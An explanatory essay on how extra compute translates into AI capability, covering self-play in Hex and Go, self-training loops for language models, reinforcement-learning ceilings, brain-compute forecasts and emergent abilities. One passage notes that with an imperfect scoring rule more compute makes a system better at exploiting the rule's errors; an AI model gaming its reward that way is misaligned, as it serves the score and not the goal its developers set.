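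He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and had each pair of versions for the same board play 1,024 games. To set the top of the scale, he matched the best versions against MoHex, a program that plays these boards perfectly. All the training took about 500 hours on ordinary graphics cards.

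On every board, the best rating stays at the level of random play at first, then rises by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute until it reaches perfect play. The rise was smooth, though Jones had wondered whether a sudden insight would make the curve jump.

He also noticed a resemblance to a simple lottery. Suppose two players draw random numbers, one for each unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws holds the highest number two-thirds of the time, and Jones's agents won about that often against opponents with half their compute. In Elo terms, the lottery gives exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase, a figure that *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses as a baseline for judging how well language-model agents use extra compute. The same baseline is useful for games:

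| Case | Elo points for ten times the compute | Win rate with twice the opponent's compute | Compute needed for odds of ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 70% | 6 times |
| Lottery | 400 | 67% | 10 times |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 59% | 66 times |
| Simulated football | about 200 | 59% | 100 times |

Neumann and Gros derived the football figures from another group's chart. The figures are for simulated humanoid players and count training data instead of compute. Extra compute helped slightly more in Hex than extra lottery draws would have, and a good deal less in Connect Four and Pentago. Neumann and Gros trained with mostly standard settings and warn that better tuning may change the exact slopes.

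None of these lines bends upwards. If compute grew fivefold a year, as it has for leading language models, the best Hex program would gain about 350 Elo points a year and the best Connect Four program about 150. The yearly gain would stay the same until a program approached perfect play, then drop to zero. The largest Connect Four agents have already reached that point. They came within ten Elo points of a program that has solved the game, and adding more parameters made no further difference.

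Reaching this ceiling takes more compute in harder games. Each extra row and column in Hex multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so the largest board needs more than 100,000 times as much as the smallest. The slope doesn't get steeper on larger boards, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out. More hardware can therefore keep improving play for longer in a bigger game, but each tenfold increase adds no more than it does in a smaller one.

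More recent work extends the method to tasks without an opponent. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) simulates two-player contests from agents' separate results, calculates Elo ratings from these contests, and fits a straight line to the ratings against the logarithm of compute. The researchers chose a straight line because Elo is already logarithmic, so the fit alone is weak evidence against an upward bend.

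Developers can also use more compute while the program plays, by having it run a larger search. Jones found that a program trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one fifteenth as much compute during play. This trade-off ends when the search has shrunk to a single position. AlphaZero's trained network let it rely on far less search than Stockfish, examining 80,000 chess positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Extra search also has diminishing returns in Hex, where any given network's rating levels off as the search grows.

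### Why programs pass people so quickly

In about five weeks, OpenAI's bot went from beating a player near the bottom of the rankings to winning a game against one near the very top. In the table above, its opponents' percentile rank rose 43 points during June and another 42 in the following eight days. This apparent acceleration could come from skill growing at a constant rate, because rank depends on how many players the bot has passed, and most players are close together in skill near the middle. The same steady growth would raise its rank more slowly near the top, where there are fewer players to pass.

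DeepMind's Go programs allow a check over a longer period. The ratings come from a tournament with five seconds per move.

| Program | Date | Elo | Points gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015, beat the European champion | 3,144 | – |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016, beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 | 119 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017, beat top professionals 60–0 | 4,858 | 112 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017, published | 5,185 | 36 |

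In the five months between the first two matches, Go programs went from defeating a European champion to defeating one of the best players in history, which shocked the public. That was a gain of about 600 Elo points. Programs gained almost twice as many over the next ten months, at nearly the same monthly pace, and by then no human could match them. The strongest human player at the time, Ke Jie, was rated about 3,700, while DeepMind (2017) rates Crazy Stone, an earlier Go program, at about 1,900. The gap between a European champion and the world's best player is therefore small compared with the range of ratings that programs have covered, which starts far below that gap and ends far above it.

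The table has only four entries, and DeepMind changed the design between them. AlphaGo Lee also used 48 specialised chips to play, while the two newest programs used four, so the gain from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master would have been larger on equal hardware. Even so, the ratings are no evidence that passing human level sped up progress.

Win rates against people exaggerate the speed in the same way. A program that gains a steady 115 rating points a month goes from an expected score of 9% against a given champion to 91% in seven months, and after that its games against people hardly show its progress. Chess engines reached that stage years ago. Fogelson and colleagues remark that any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, so further improvements to chess engines no longer affect who wins.

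### What people supplied

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* lists two things about Go that people built into AlphaGo Zero besides the rules and the scoring method. Its network was structured to match the 19×19 board, and its training used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position produces an equivalent one.

The designers also contributed much that is not on that list. In one experiment, switching to a residual network, a newer type, raised the program's rating by over 600 Elo points. Merging the two networks of the earlier AlphaGo programs into one added about another 600. If extra compute raised ratings as much in Go as in Hex, matching either change would take about 16 times the hardware. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* quotes David Silver, who led the work, telling reporters that "algorithms matter much more" than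 data and computation.

Most real tasks lack the conditions that let this method work without human supervision. The search depends on rules that specify the exact result of each move, which let the program try thousands of continuations and undo them all. A doctor can't try several drugs on a patient and undo their effects before choosing one.

The speed of each attempt matters just as much. At one attempt a day, a system would need more than 13,000 years to make as many attempts as AlphaGo Zero made in its first run. Robots can practise side by side, but each still has to move through the real world. Even video games can be slow. OpenAI notes that Dota's program needs milliseconds to calculate each step, while chess and Go engines need nanoseconds, which helps to explain why OpenAI used 128,000 processor cores. Smithsonian Magazine names protein folding, drug composition and particle physics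 as fields where a computer might simulate the problem well enough for this kind of learning.

A perfect scoring rule is even rarer. Even in Go, the usual Chinese and Japanese scoring is ambiguous when a game stops early, so the researchers used a stricter method in training. Dota has a clear winner, but OpenAI still added rewards for staying healthy and for landing killing blows. Nobody can write a rule that decides whether a legal argument or a business plan is good. If the scoring rule is only roughly right, more compute also makes the system better at exploiting the rule's errors.

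Finally, a copy of the learner is a useful opponent only if it plays the kinds of strategies the learner will later face. After the Dota bot beat the professionals, OpenAI let visitors at the tournament try to defeat it by any means. In more than 1,000 games, they found three methods that worked. In one, the player got the game's computer-controlled soldiers to chase him around the map until dozens were following, while the bot's tower slowly fell. Millions of evenly matched games hadn't prepared the bot for this. OpenAI expected it could fix each weakness by having people change what the bot practised, much as it had done with the magic wand.

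## Language models that train on their own output

Language models can train in a loop much like self-play wherever there is a way to tell good answers from bad ones. The model writes several answers to a problem, a check selects the good ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. The improved model then starts the next round, often on harder problems. Because the model produces its own training data, the supply grows with hardware, unlike the supply of human text.

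A widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares a model's answers to the same problem. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem and 4 of them match the known solution. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so the average reward is 0.25. The reward for each right answer is 0.75 above the average, and the reward for each wrong one is 0.25 below it. Training divides these differences by the spread of the rewards, then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

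### Who supplies the check

The check can come from a program, from people or from the model itself. A program can compare an answer with an answer key or run code against tests. STaR, a method from 2022, used an answer key. The model wrote out its reasoning on each problem, then trained on the reasoning that had led to correct answers. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *J-Zero* that such methods are limited by the answers people have supplied.

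The best-known later example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025). DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it worked solutions. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training took 100,000 GPU-hours (the running time of all the graphics chips added together). That was only 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining, so developers had a lot of room to increase it, and they soon did.

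People can also judge the answers, usually by comparing examples, and developers then train a scoring model on those comparisons. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that human judgment is expensive and gives little guidance in fields where the model already does better than people. SPIN, a method from 2024, reduces the expense by training a model to prefer reference answers from an existing collection over its own. The model can't learn more this way once its answers are as good as the references.

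In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, also from 2024, the same model writes the answers and scores them. Training then favours its highest-scoring answer over its lowest-scoring one. The method needs no answer key and works for essays as well as maths problems, but Chu and colleagues warn that it can reinforce the model's biases.

### Why a model's own check stops helping

A model can learn from its own judgement only if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song and colleagues measure this with the generation-verification gap:

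$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy of the answers the check accepts} - \text{accuracy of all answers}$$

Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and its check accepts all the right ones and half the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 50 right and 25 wrong, so 67% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 50% of all the answers, a gap of 17 percentage points. If training reproduces the accepted answers perfectly, the model's accuracy rises to 67%.

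The next round depends on which wrong answers the check accepts:

| Round | Accuracy if the check misses a random half of the errors | Accuracy if the same kinds of error always fool it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 67% |
| 3 | 89% | 67% |
| 4 | 94% | 67% |

In the middle column, the odds of a right answer double every round, so they grow exponentially even with a mediocre check. In the right-hand column, the first round removes every error the check can detect, and later rounds bring no further improvement.

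Real models are closer to the right-hand column. Song and colleagues ran several rounds with four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on a set of school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. They note that earlier work, including the paper on self-rewarding models, had found the same. The gap closed at a similar rate in all four models, so a model with ten times as many parameters didn't keep improving for more rounds.

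When the models reasoned before scoring an answer, more pretraining compute did increase the relative gap, which is the gap as a share of the possible improvement. The relative gap rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, but the gap in percentage points showed no such trend. Song and colleagues also paired models of different sizes. Using a larger model to check answers widened the gap, while using a larger model to write them narrowed it, because a better writer's errors are harder to spot. Scaling up a model that does both jobs therefore has two opposing effects on the gap.

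The size of the gap also depends on the task. On 4×4 sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model solved only 9%, but keeping only the answers it judged correct raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained practically nothing, even though checking a sudoku only means looking for repeated numbers. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point at every size, presumably because recognising a right answer requires the same facts as producing it. However, *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that a model learning new facts can recognise a right answer before it can produce one, though this gap usually closes as it learns them.

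### Models that write their own problems

Two methods from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, also removed the need for human-written problems. In both, a challenger writes problems and a solver tries to answer them. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) explains that Absolute Zero trains one model for both roles, while R-Zero trains two. Absolute Zero uses programming tasks and checks the results by running the code. R-Zero has the solver answer each problem many times and treats the most common answer as correct. It keeps problems of medium difficulty, which the solver gets right some of the time.

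R-Zero's vote works well as long as the solver is usually right. If 60% of its answers to a problem contain the same mistake, training reinforces that mistake, and the risk grows as the problems get harder.

Chu and colleagues tried to fix this by improving the check along with the model. Their system, J-Zero, has a challenger, a solver and a judge. The judge scores the answers, and between rounds it trains on pairs of answers ranked by how the models produced them. In some pairs, the solver wrote the better answer and the challenger, which was not trained to answer problems, wrote the worse one. In others, the better answer came from splitting the problem into parts and solving each separately, and the worse one from solving it all at once.

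The comparison of J-Zero with R-Zero and G-Zero, another 2026 method, started all three from the same model with 4 billion parameters. Each score is the average of results in mathematics, general reasoning and following instructions.

| Method | Starting score | Best score | When progress stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Zero | 44.9 | 47.4 | After round 2 |
| R-Zero | 44.9 | 49.6 | After round 2 |
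| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 44.9 | 52.7 | Around round 3 |
| J-Zero with an improving judge | 44.9 | 54.4 | Still rising at round 10 |

The two versions of J-Zero improved at a similar pace for three rounds. The solver then became too capable for the fixed judge, which could no longer tell the solver's good answers from its bad ones.

J-Zero also shows some of the feedback that the argument for acceleration depends on. An outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the answers in the training pairs. In the first round, it preferred the answer assembled from parts only 21% of the time, because the solver was too weak to solve the parts reliably. In later rounds it did so 70% to 80% of the time, so the improved solver was producing better training material for the judge. This feedback kept progress going, but J-Zero gained slightly less than one point per round on average, compared with about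 2.4 points in each of R-Zero's two good rounds. J-Zero also gained less in total when it started from a model twice as large, 7.9 points instead of 9.5.

The method used human input, although Chu and colleagues describe it as using no data. The judge began as an existing scoring model, and the researchers used benchmark scores to decide when to stop training and which version to keep. They lacked the resources to test models above 8 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the gains would last as long in a leading model.

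Agents that use tools have run into the same limit. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to search for information by answering questions that they generate themselves. The solver, which answers the questions, made most of its progress in the first 50 training steps. A second round added 4.9% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 1.6% for the 7-billion-parameter one, and further rounds added little or nothing.

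People can still make these loops faster. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* has a model generate many problems and selects the useful ones, instead of training a challenger. It got results comparable to R-Zero's in 52% to 61% less time, which has the same effect as doubling the hardware once.

### What more training compute buys

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reinforcement learning with an automatic check responds to compute. They trained mostly on mathematics problems, held back 1,000 of them, and measured the share of attempts at those that were correct. For a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, this pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

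$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate before training, $C$ is the compute used so far, and $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. In the longest run, $B$ was 1.7, which gives these gains:

| Compute, relative to the midpoint | Share of the total gain so far | Added by the last doubling, in percentage points |
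|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 3% | – |
| 1/4 | 9% | 6 |
| 1/2 | 24% | 15 |
| 1 | 50% | 26 |
| 2 | 76% | 26 |
| 4 | 91% | 15 |
| 8 | 97% | 6 |

Up to the curve's midpoint, each doubling of compute adds more than the one before, so a researcher who stopped there might expect progress to keep speeding up. After the midpoint, the gains from each doubling shrink as quickly as they grew. Even the early speed-up may come mostly from the fitted formula, because Khatri and colleagues left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of most fits, and the pass rate rose quickly and almost in a straight line during those hours.

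The evidence is stronger for the later part of the curve. When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. The curve's ceiling was about 64.5%.

Some changes raise this ceiling, while others mainly help the model reach it sooner. A larger model, longer answers, more problems per training step and a better formula for turning rewards into adjustments all raised it. So did more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. Because of rounding, the software that generated the answers and the software that trained the model calculated slightly different probabilities for the same words. Reducing this mismatch raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one version of the method. Cutting the time that chips spent waiting for each other made training much more efficient but barely changed the ceiling.

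The most useful way to use more hardware is to start from a larger model. Llama 4 Scout overtook the much smaller 8-billion-parameter model with one sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Jones's results in Hex support the same conclusion. But a larger language model first needs more pretraining, which also has diminishing returns.

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of training to a model with a trillion parameters. The model learned more from each example than a version with 104 billion parameters and reached a higher performance ceiling. The researchers gave it no worked solutions, but they had to intervene several times. In the first stage, its answers became so long and repetitive that training grew unstable. The researchers had the model produce several answers to each problem, kept the shortest correct one, removed redundant parts and retrained the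 original model on the result. They then changed the training formula so that long answers stopped having more influence than short ones.

The exact ceiling is hard to predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that two curves fit its results well over the range it measured. One has a ceiling, and the other adds the same number of points for every tenfold increase in compute. Khatri and colleagues also tried a power law, which predicted a final pass rate of 100% or 74% depending on which early results they included. Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve, but in all of these curves each extra GPU-hour eventually adds less than the one before.

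### New abilities or more reliable ones

Training on its own output could let a model take on harder problems each round if it teaches the model new abilities. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, the improvement will eventually run out.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many tries at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving a problem is

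$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Success per try, problem A | Success per try, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better if it gets only one try, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 tries. In another experiment, the success rate on the training problems with one try (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the rate with 256 tries (pass@256)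 fell.

A model can guess the right number if it has enough tries, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a school mathematics set. The original model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one solution with valid reasoning. The results were the same for programming, where guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes all its tests.

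On this view, reinforcement learning can at best make a model succeed in one try at everything it could previously do in many tries. That still leaves a lot to gain, since with six training methods, the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256. Better reliability also lets a model complete much longer tasks.

More recent results mostly support the view that reliability accounts for the larger part of the gain. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they started from. The trained models improved mainly by finishing their answers within the length limit when it was tight, and by getting finished answers right more often when they had enough room. Problems that the original model had failed in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points on any set, after subtracting the reverse cases.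 The original model might have solved some of these on a ninth try, so the true gain from new abilities is probably even smaller. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and 3.5% of these successes held up.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds much the same for factual questions. Training makes it easier to get the right fact out of a model, but the original model does nearly as well when it has 256 tries.

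The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that pretraining covers poorly. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained a model to find its way through pictures of mazes. The original model never solved a maze with two or more turns, even in 512 tries. After training, it solved about 10% of those with two turns. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to find and use information. After three rounds of training, the agent's best result in two tries beat the original model's best in sixteen. Sixteen tries may be too few to show a new ability, though, because Yue's original models often needed far more to catch up with the trained ones.

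The model's earlier training also matters. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on a partly pretrained model improved both pass@1 and pass@32. When the same model was first trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The worked solutions had already supplied most of what the model could have learned from its own attempts.

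A model can gain and lose abilities at the same time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 tries. The model learned to solve some of them during training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the overall score did not show the gain. Training only on the hardest problems raised the overall score above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

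Researchers disagree on when the new abilities appear. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that a model first concentrates on what already works and finds new solutions only after long training. Tang and colleagues report the opposite order for their much larger model, with a short period of discovery followed by a long one of refinement.

Both sides can accept that discovery is limited because a model has to find a right answer before training can reinforce it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) finds that a model learns a new action once that action has succeeded in enough groups of attempts. The researchers could calculate the required number of groups in advance, and it held for models of different sizes.

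Because of this limit, hard problems take a lot of computation. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each try, it needs about 690 tries for an even chance of solving it at least once. At one in a million, it needs about 690,000. Each tenfold increase in hardware therefore brings within reach problems that the model is ten times less likely to solve on a given try. Learning easier problems first can shorten the search by raising the model's chance of solving harder ones, but someone or something still has to provide problems of the right difficulty.

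### When a model's own output makes it worse

A model that trains on its own answers without any check gradually loses the rarer ones. Suppose it gives a certain answer once in 1,000 times, and the next version trains on 1,000 of its answers. There is a 37% chance that the rare answer isn't among them. If it isn't, the next version has no example to learn from and may never produce that answer again. Over many rounds, the output gets less varied and mistakes build up, which researchers call model collapse.

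More samples slow this loss but don't prevent it, since some answers are always too rare to appear. Song and colleagues cite several studies in which models got worse after training on their own output, and others in which a reliable check prevented this. *G-Zero* (2026) treats careful filtering as essential for systems that generate all their own data. Developers also usually mix in human text, so that the rare answers have another source.

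A check prevents errors from piling up, but it can still reduce the variety of a model's answers. In experiments by Song and colleagues, repeated rounds of training made a model more likely to succeed when given a few tries but less likely when given many, even though a check filtered every round. They suggest the model failed to recognise unusual but correct answers. A vote, like the one R-Zero uses, has this problem by design, because it rejects any answer that most attempts did not reach.

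Several remedies partly work. J-Zero penalises the challenger for writing near-copies of the same problem. Khatri and colleagues stopped using a problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time, which raised the ceiling on the model's performance. When Yue and colleagues had the model write 32 answers to each problem instead of 8, its success over many tries improved slightly, though the original model still overtook it. They also tried a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

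## Whether abilities appear at hardware thresholds

So far, extra compute has brought smooth gains that eventually shrink. A hardware threshold, the minimum compute at which an ability or method works, would break that pattern. Forecasters have looked for one at the processing power of the human brain. Researchers have also reported thresholds for particular language model skills and for training methods that help only in large runs.

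### Computers as powerful as a brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI improves at about the same rate as the computers available to researchers. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he listed what robot vision could do at different computer speeds, measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, at 10 a patch of grey, and at 100 a road. To place human ability on this scale, he compared computers with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

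The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 100 \times 10 = 10^9$$

instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives $10^{14}$ for the whole brain. Moravec checked this against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips matched a general-purpose computer with a thirtieth of that speed, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.

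The philosopher Nick Bostrom counted signals between neurons instead. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he multiplied $10^{11}$ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The product is $2.5 \times 10^{17}$, which he gave as $10^{17}$ operations per second. He treated this as the upper limit and Moravec's figure as the lower one. He also assumed that computer speed would double every 12 to 18 months.

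| Threshold | Forecast | Reached | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{14}$ on the best supercomputer | 2004–2008 (Bostrom) | 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L | No dramatic breakthrough, according to Bostrom |
| $10^{17}$ on the best supercomputer | 2015–2024 (Bostrom) | 2018, IBM's Summit | OpenAI's first GPT model, which needed extra training for each task |
| $10^{14}$ on a cheap machine | 2020s (Moravec) | About 2022, a graphics card | ChatGPT, which ran in data centres |

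These hardware forecasts were very good. Moravec had a price of about $1,000 in mind. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card cost $1,600 in 2022, or around $900 in 1998 money, and performs about 80 trillion operations per second. An operation isn't quite the same as an instruction, so the comparison is rough. But AI made no unusual progress when supercomputers passed either level. In 2008, Bostrom still saw no major breakthrough, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

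Nobody knows where the threshold lies. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his earliest estimate, from the 1970s, was only about $10^{12}$. In 2005, Bostrom added a figure of $2 \times 10^{19}$ for simulating the brain at the level of detail the Blue Brain project was aiming for. If hardware power doubles every 18 months, it takes about 36 years to get from the lowest of these estimates to the highest.

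Both men also estimated the speed needed to run a brain, but training a system takes far more computation than running it. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train. That would have taken over 30 years at $10^{14}$ operations per second, compared with weeks at $10^{17}$. So even a researcher who knew how to build GPT-3 could not have trained it on the best supercomputer of 2005.

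Bostrom wrote that a brain-like system would need a learning rule, a suitable initial structure and plenty of sensory data as well as hardware. He guessed that by 2012 neuroscience might supply the knowledge that nobody yet had. He doubted backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each parameter should change, because it seemed to scale badly beyond a few thousand neurons. But today's language models learn by backpropagation, from text that people wrote.

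Moravec's chart of computing power per dollar also shows one of the few cases of real acceleration. It curves upwards on a logarithmic scale because the doubling time fell from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. Moravec thought it might fall further. Genewein and colleagues use a growth factor of 1.5 per year, and at that rate computing power per dollar now takes about 20 months to double.

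### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, based the comparison on the compute needed to train a brain rather than run one. Her model estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system and when a developer could afford that compute. A transformative system is one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

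The answer depends on what counts as training a brain, so Cotra used six "biological anchors". As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, one is all the computation a human brain does from birth to age 32, and another is all the computation nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved. Three more use scaling laws to estimate the compute needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain. These three differ in how long the system has to act before it finds out whether it did well. If the wait is a thousand times as long, training takes about a thousand times the compute.

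The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing the model in *Biological Anchors*, uses $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for the brain. Thirty-two years are about a billion seconds, so a brain uses about $10^{24}$ FLOP by age 32. Google's language model PaLM exceeded that in 2022, with $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of training. It could explain jokes and solve many school mathematics problems, but it was far from able to do most people's jobs. Cotra's estimate for this anchor was higher, about $10^{28}$ FLOP, because she allowed for machines that learn less efficiently than brains, and she gave the anchor a weight of only 5%. The largest training runs of 2026, at an estimated $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, are within a factor of ten of her estimate.

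Together, the anchors gave a median date of around 2050, which now looks late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, Alexander attributes the error more to Cotra's forecast of compute growth than to the anchors. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. An increase of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one.

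Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. She relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a program from 2012 had fallen 44-fold in seven years. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, about 30% a year, while Alexander puts the actual figure at 200%. With the corrected rates, Tom Davidson's later version of the model gives 2030 instead of 2043.

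Growth was therefore much faster than Cotra expected, but that doesn't show it accelerated, because 3.6 and 10.7 are both constant yearly factors. Nobody can tell yet which anchor, if any, was right, because AI has not changed the world on the scale she meant.

### Skills that small models lack

PaLM's developers reported that its scores jumped on about a quarter of the tasks in a large collection of tests. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it can't be predicted from the smaller models' results.

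One example is arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers after seeing a few solved problems. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, at 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about $10^{23}$ FLOP. The two families needed different amounts of compute for the same skill, so even here the threshold doesn't depend on hardware alone.

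Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the scoring. A sum usually counts as right only if every digit is right. Suppose an answer has ten parts, the model gets each part right independently with the same probability, and ten times the compute halves its errors:

| Compute | Parts right | Whole answers right |
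|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 80% | 11% |
| 100 | 90% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 78% |

As accuracy per part rises from 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from about 11% to about 60%. The right-hand column starts near zero, climbs quickly and then slows down, although nothing unusual happens to the model at any point. A short test makes the jump look even sharper. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would probably score zero, since it gets only one answer in 165 right.

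Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jump became a smooth rise. When they used more test questions, they found that the small models did better than chance. In the large collection of tests, over 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that checks only whether the model ranks the right option first. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

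Wei and colleagues had already noticed that, in several of their cases, the probability small models assigned to the right answer rose steadily as the models grew, while their test scores stayed flat. But Wei later defended strict scoring in a blog post, arguing that someone who asks for a sum has no use for a nearly right answer. Both positions are reasonable, because one concerns what happens inside the model and the other concerns what users can do with it.

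Later studies found thresholds that strict scoring doesn't explain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes at the same pretraining loss. On some tasks, all the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. This threshold is in how well a model predicts text, so a model with better data or a better algorithm can reach it on less hardware.

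Extra training can also move the threshold. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained small models directly on a task and found that these models began to beat guessing at a smaller scale than models without that training. From the size of the shift, they could sometimes predict when ordinary models would acquire the skill, using models trained with as little as a quarter of the compute.

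Whether a model learns a skill also depends partly on chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same small networks many times from different random starting points. Only some runs learned the skill, and larger networks succeeded more often. Developers usually train only one model of each size, so they may see a jump in ability where the chance of learning the skill is rising gradually.

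Some abilities do appear suddenly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how networks abruptly learn, early in training, to continue patterns from earlier in the text. The change is visible in the loss itself, so a strict test can't have caused it. Researchers still disagree mostly about how common such changes are and whether anyone can predict them. Few of the larger claims about hardware depend on this dispute, because a skill that appears suddenly doesn't have to improve faster afterwards.

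### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Training methods can also have thresholds. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter, distinguishes between compute-independent advances, which already help in small training runs, and compute-dependent advances, which bring little benefit or even do harm in small runs but help in large ones.

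He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago measured each advance by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to reach the same loss. Three compute-independent advances together gave a gain of about 3.5 in a network with 165 million parameters. They used other studies to estimate a gain of 10 to 50 at large scale for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain.

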